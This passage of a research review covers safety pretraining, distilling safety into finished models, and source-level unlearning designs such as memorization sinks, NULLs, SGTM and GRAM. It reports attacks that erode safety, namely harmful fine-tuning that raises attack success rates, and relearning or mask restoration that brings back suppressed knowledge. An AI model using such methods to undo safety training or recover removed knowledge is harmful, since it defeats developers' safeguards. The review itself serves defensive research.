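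Rewriting the dangerous statements as warnings, which resembles one part of Maini's method, gave a rate of 62%. Li and colleagues cut the rate to 2% by inserting a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", at regular intervals in the training text, so that the model learned to check its own output. Their world is far simpler than the web, and their rewriting used fixed templates, so the 62% is weak evidence of how well Maini's richer texts work. But the experiment shows that a developer cannot judge what a model will be able to do by inspecting each document separately.

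### When to introduce the safety data

Maini and colleagues used their safety data from the first step of pretraining. Sam and colleagues tested whether that is the best time to start. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten text and refusals at the start, after 20% of training, after 60% or never. Each model saw only safe text until then. They ran the comparison with and without harmfulness tags.

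With ordinary text generation, the models that started seeing safety data 20% or 60% of the way through training were the safest right after pretraining. The model that saw only safe text throughout was the least safe, as in the earlier result on filtering. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, starting at about 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting immediately worked best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn which text the tag goes with. Models that started later also saw less safety data in total, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of timing, although more safety data did not consistently make a model safer.

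The earliest start was not always the best, but this is weak evidence against the Outer Onion Hypothesis because the models that started later had trained on safe text until then, and so had absorbed little that was harmful. A direct test would start training on raw web text and switch to safer data at different points.

### Transferring safety to a finished model

Maini and colleagues end their paper by insisting that safety "cannot be bolted on; it must be built in". In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) tried to add safety to an ordinary finished model. They used this model as the student and SafeLM, the model released with *Safety Pretraining*, as the teacher. The student wrote its own responses to prompts from Maini's safety data, and at each token the training moved its predictions towards SafeLM's.

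After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a student of the same size as SafeLM had an attack success rate of 5.16%, compared with 14.16% for the same model with conventional safety training and 0.80% for SafeLM itself. The method helped less with a larger model from another family, Llama 3 8B, where the rate was 11.86% instead of 16.66%. The student's advantage also disappeared once a fifth or more of the fine-tuning data was harmful. SafeLM resisted that attack better, but its rate still reached 23% with a fifth of the data harmful and 41% with two-fifths.

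A developer can therefore add some of this robustness after pretraining, even though the phrase "must be built in" seems to rule that out. But the copied robustness is weaker than the teacher's, and someone must still pretrain a safe teacher first.

Shang and colleagues also say that safety pretraining lowers general ability. SafeLM averaged 27.42% on four benchmarks, compared with 48.00% for the conventionally trained model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question, Maini and colleagues' model trained on raw data scored 27.4%, and their model trained with rewriting, refusals and moral education scored 28.8%. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so SafeLM's weakness more likely comes from a short training run than from the safety data. This also makes Shang and colleagues' comparison of SafeLM with the stronger model a less clean test of safety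 pretraining than Maini's own comparison.

Shang and colleagues repeated the exercise for knowledge, using one of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models as the teacher and Zephyr, a finished seven-billion-parameter model that already knew the hazardous biology, as the student. Unlearning with RMU lowered Zephyr's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to 28%, but fine-tuning on the mathematics problems in GSM8K raised it to 36%. The student taught by the filtered model started higher, at 31.3%, but rose only to 32.0%. This is some evidence against the view that unlearning a finished model is close to impossible, since the method is post-hoc and its effect lasted. But fine-tuning on mathematics is a mild test, and they did not report retraining the student on biology, which would show whether the knowledge was gone or only better hidden.

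## Models whose training sources can be switched off

Safety pretraining requires developers to know before training which material is harmful. They cannot know then who will request deletion, so for those requests Maini proposes a network in which a developer can switch off any one source after training. The design follows from his view, given in his "dead-end" post, that post-hoc deletion fails because of entanglement.

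### Where memorized data sits

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues looked for memorized examples inside image classifiers. They mislabeled 10% of the training pictures. Nothing in a picture of a frog suggests the label "truck", so a model that gives that label must have memorized it.

Earlier work had placed memorization in a network's last few layers. To test this, the team reset one layer at a time and retrained it on correctly labelled pictures only, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, the network still gave mislabelled pictures their wrong labels. The retrained layer had not been trained on those pictures, so the other layers must have held the information. The team then switched off neurons, starting with the most influential, until the model's answer changed. This took about 5 neurons for a mislabelled picture and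 16 for a correctly labelled one, and the neurons were scattered across many layers.

A memory could therefore be small and still hard to find, so the team tried choosing its location in advance. They trained networks in which some neurons were active for every picture and others only for particular pictures. Switching off the picture-specific neurons after training cut accuracy on mislabelled photographs from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training photographs fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, while accuracy on new photographs rose slightly.

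Wrong labels are probably an easy case, because they are unrelated to the general skill of recognizing pictures. Ordinary text is harder to separate, as Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan found in *Memorization Sinks* (2025). They trained a small language model on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times each. For comparison, they trained another model with random strings of tokens attached to the repeated stories. They then used two existing methods to find and switch off the neurons responsible for the memorized text. One method worked well on the random strings, but both worked poorly on the ordinary stories and did more damage to the model.

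They attribute this to the story using the same language as every other story, which lets the model memorize it by adjusting neurons it already uses for language in general. They also prove that, in a simplified two-layer network, training does not settle on a solution that stores memorized text separately, because training tends towards small weights and reusing existing features keeps the weights smaller. The paper calls entanglement "inevitable" under standard training, but a proof about such a simple network cannot establish that for a real language model.

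Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether entanglement makes unlearning harder. They trained six models on Wikipedia, varying the share of training in which they steered biology into its own weights from none to all, and then tried to unlearn biology with three standard methods. For the same amount of forgetting, the damage to other knowledge was about a quarter as large in the most separated models under two of the methods. Under the third, it was only 1.3 times lower, a difference within the margin of error.

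Image generators show a similar pattern. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), methods that thoroughly erased horses also spoiled pictures of donkeys and zebras. Both studies support Maini's view that, because of entanglement, deletion damages knowledge the model should keep. But they measured this damage, so they do not show that entanglement also explains why deleted knowledge comes back.

### Why sinks learn a source's facts first

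In 2025, Ghosal and colleagues tried an obvious remedy by letting the repeated stories change only certain "memorization" neurons and all other text change the remaining "general" neurons. It failed in two ways. The general neurons learned less because they were not trained on the repeated stories. Switching off the memorization neurons also harmed the model more the longer it had trained, because the general neurons had developed alongside them and come to depend on their output.

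Memorization sinks are meant to avoid both problems. The shared neurons are active for every text and learn from all of them. The sinks are additional neurons, and each text activates its own fixed selection of them. Nobody labels information as general or specific to one text.

Suppose only one article states that Ana Ruiz works at the Northgate dairy. When the model trains on that article, the shared neurons and the article's sinks both change in ways that make the model more likely to produce "Northgate". Training on thousands of other articles then gradually undoes the change in the shared neurons. The sinks keep more of their change because they are updated only when the model reads one of the few articles that use them.

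The next time the model trains on the article, the sinks already supply part of the answer, so the error is smaller and training changes the shared neurons less. After enough repetitions, the sinks predict the fact by themselves, and its trace in the shared neurons fades. By contrast, many articles mention that dairies sell milk, and each one reinforces that fact in the shared neurons.

This account depends on the model being trained on each text more than once. After a single pass, the sinks have no later chance to take over, although the model is also less likely to memorize a text it has seen only once.

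In practice, the separation was incomplete, and some memorization remained in the shared neurons. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The method also depends on identifying a repeated text as the same one each time. It still worked when 10% of these identifications were wrong, but much less well when half were.

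### How NULLs works

In June 2026, Ghosal and colleagues used sinks to build models from which chosen sources can be deleted. In these natively unlearnable models (NULLs), a source can be a document, a publisher or a group of texts on one topic. Their Wikipedia model treats each article as a source.

1. In every layer, the developer divides the neurons of the fully connected part, which earlier research links to factual knowledge, into 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks.
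2. A pseudo-random number generator uses the article's title to pick 100 of the sinks. The same title always gives the same 100, so nobody has to store a list.
3. Training proceeds as usual, except that a mask sets the output of the other 7,900 sinks to zero while the model reads that article.
4. When someone later enters a prompt, the system finds the source whose text is most similar to it and applies that source's mask.
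5. To delete an article, the developer either stops applying its mask or permanently sets the weights of its 100 sinks to zero.

Each article uses 100 of the 8,000 sinks in the pool, or 1/80, so two articles share an average of 100 × 1/80 = 1.25 sinks per layer. With about 6 million articles, each sink serves about 6,000,000 / 80 = 75,000 of them. The pool can serve millions of sources because only the combination of 100 sinks identifies an article.

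### Unlearning an article and a series of books

Ghosal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on seven passes through Wikipedia. They used GPT-5 to turn its sentences into fill-in-the-blank questions and scored the answers with the truth ratio. In this paper a high ratio means the model knows the fact, the reverse of TOFU. To test deletion, they replaced an article's mask with that of the most similar other article and compared the results with those of a retrained model.

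They sorted the facts into three groups. Unique facts appeared in only one article, and the retrained model could not predict them. Inferred facts also appeared in only one article, but the retrained model could work them out from what it had learned elsewhere. Shared facts appeared in several articles. After the mask change, the model lost the unique facts and kept the inferred and shared ones, much like the retrained model. Gradient ascent and NPO, applied to an ordinary model, damaged facts in related articles about as fast as they removed facts in the target article.

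This is good evidence of precise deletion, because a method that suppressed the whole topic would have lost the inferred and shared facts too. In another experiment, on a quarter of Wikipedia, giving articles more sinks in common caused article-specific knowledge to leak slightly into the shared neurons.

The other main experiment used the seven Harry Potter books. Ghosal and colleagues divided a large collection of web text into 5,000 topic clusters and added the books as one more source. They trained one model on all of this text and a comparison model on the web text alone. With the books' mask off, the first model predicted passages from the books no better than the comparison model did and scored about the same on 200 questions. Given the opening words about Mr and Mrs Dursley, it continued with text about a city council approving an offer.

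They also tried to recover the books. An automated search for prompts that would reproduce passages gave Adversarial Compression Ratios similar to the comparison model's. In the relearning test, they fine-tuned the model on some of the text and measured how well it predicted the rest. It improved at about the same rate as the comparison model. In an ordinary model, relearning reversed the effect of NPO within 10 training steps. They ran these two attacks only on the books, so it is unknown whether a single Wikipedia article would be as hard to recover.

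The design had no visible cost in general ability, compared with an ordinary model with the same number of parameters.

| Test | NULLs | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 42.8% | 43.4% |
| Winogrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | 53.0% | 51.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 63.9% | 63.1% |
| Average | 56.0% | 55.5% |

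The differences are within the margin of error. But Winogrande offers two options per question, so both models did little better than guessing. Scores this low are weak evidence about abilities that appear only in stronger models.

### Whether switching off a source removes it

Every deletion test in the paper changed the mask and left the weights as they were, so the article or book is still in the model. This may be as good as removal for customers who can reach the model only through a company's website and cannot choose the mask, but it is only suppression for anyone who has the weights. An article's title determines its mask, so a person with the weights, the code and the title could turn the article back on without any training.

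The relearning test has the same limitation. It covers an attacker who can fine-tune the model but cannot choose the mask, as might happen if a company offers fine-tuning as a service. An attacker with the weights could restore the books' mask without fine-tuning.

Zeroing the sinks would delete what they hold, but Ghosal and colleagues only mention this option and don't report testing it. A single deletion would also remove an average of 1.25 of every other article's 100 sinks per layer, which is probably harmless. But each deletion zeroes about 1/80 of the sinks that are left, so after 55 deletions the pool and every remaining article would have lost about half of their sinks (0.9875^55 ≈ 0.50). In the experiments on a quarter of Wikipedia, a model trained with 50 sinks per article had an average truth ratio of about 1 on article-specific facts, which means that it hardly favored the right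 answer over the wrong ones. With 250 sinks, the ratio was about 5.8.

A company can therefore honour many requests by withholding masks, or a few by zeroing sinks, but the published design does not offer a way to permanently delete thousands of articles. Some storage of this kind may be unavoidable. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal prove that deletion using only the finished model and the data to be forgotten is not always possible, and that a model able to honour many requests for such deletion must memorize information about its training data.

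Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The developer must define the sources before training, and requests that match no source remain an open problem. For example, a request to remove a person mentioned in forty articles matches no single source, and switching off all forty might leave the facts that the articles have in common, because the shared neurons hold them. The team does not know whether the separation survives post-training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, and they tested no model substantially larger than one billion parameters.

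When an experiment required knowledge from an article, the researchers supplied the correct mask. A deployed system would have to find that mask among millions, and it would apply only one article's mask to a question that draws on two. Ghosal and colleagues leave such questions to future work.

### Other ways to isolate sources

Other groups give each source or topic its own weights, which makes permanent deletion simpler but limits the number of sources. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a general technique for this, using masks on the training updates to control which data can change which part of the network. The version that failed in *Memorization Sinks* was modelled on this technique.

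Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the technique and called their version selective gradient masking (SGTM). They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Training on biology articles could change only that part. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. This may be why they avoided most of the damage that Maini's group saw. The model needed only about 5% more computation than an ordinary one to reach the same general performance.

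The researchers set the reserved weights to zero after training, so their relearning test involves an actual deletion. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one. Reaching that level took the same number of tokens for a model trained without biology and neighbouring subjects, and one-seventh as many for a model unlearned with RMU.

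SGTM also tolerates labelling mistakes, because biology in an unlabelled article still tends to change the part of the model that already specializes in biology. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the material to remove. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from one million tokens.

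Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this approach to several topics and larger models. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive topic. The topics were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. In the main experiment, text on these topics also changed the shared weights about half the time. GRAM therefore largely avoids the objection from Maini's group that gradient-routing designs prevent sources from learning jointly.

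One GRAM model closely matched five models trained separately on different selections of topics, using a fifth of the training compute. It also resisted a short round of relearning about as well as they did, whereas relearning mostly reversed post-hoc unlearning. When half of the training data had no topic labels, GRAM's knowledge of a removed topic matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for data filtering. With complete labels, however, GRAM did only about as well as a simpler method that trains a model without the sensitive topics and then adds a small set of weights for each one.

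The results held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal became more effective as models got larger. This is encouraging for Maini's general approach, but it isn't direct evidence about NULLs. Roland and colleagues contrast NULLs with their own work because the NULLs work isolates many individual facts at one model size. They don't know how post-training would affect GRAM either.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) offers the firmest guarantee that a source's influence can be removed. It starts from a model trained on public data and freezes it. Each data owner trains a separate module, called an expert, on private data that never leaves the owner's computers. No other part of the model learns from that data, so removing the expert removes all of the data's influence. The combined model scored 41% higher than the public model on average, in relative terms. But the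 experts cannot learn from one another's data during training, and a separate expert for each of six million articles would be impractical.

| Design | What the tests could switch off | Largest model (parameters) | Method of deletion tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| NULLs | Any of about 6 million articles | 1 billion | Using another source's mask |
| SGTM | One subject | 254 million | Setting the reserved weights to zero |
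| GRAM | Four topics (20 in a small test) | 5 billion | Leaving out a module |
| FlexOlmo | Seven datasets | 37 billion | Leaving out an expert |

NULLs, SGTM and GRAM all rely at least partly on training to separate general knowledge from specific knowledge. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue from experiments on image generators that controlling this separation explicitly works better. They split the description of each training picture into two parts. For example, they split "a dark assault rifle resting on sand" into "an assault rifle", which goes to a removable part of the model, and "a dark object resting on sand", which goes to a shared part.

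They compared this with a simpler design, similar to GRAM, that has a removable module but does not split the descriptions. Dogs were the permitted subject and everything else was restricted. On a score that combines drawing the permitted subjects correctly with not drawing the restricted ones, their explicit method reached 0.95 and the simpler design 0.91. Most of that gap comes from better pictures of dogs. The simpler design produced a recognizable restricted subject for only 1% of the prompts that asked for one, compared with 0% for their method. Their method had a clearer advantage on a second measure, based on how closely the output resembled real pictures of restricted subjects.

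Explicit control was also less effective on a larger, more varied set of pictures. The model still drew restricted subjects for 13% of the prompts that requested them, compared with 6% for a model trained only on permitted pictures and 56% for one trained on all the pictures.
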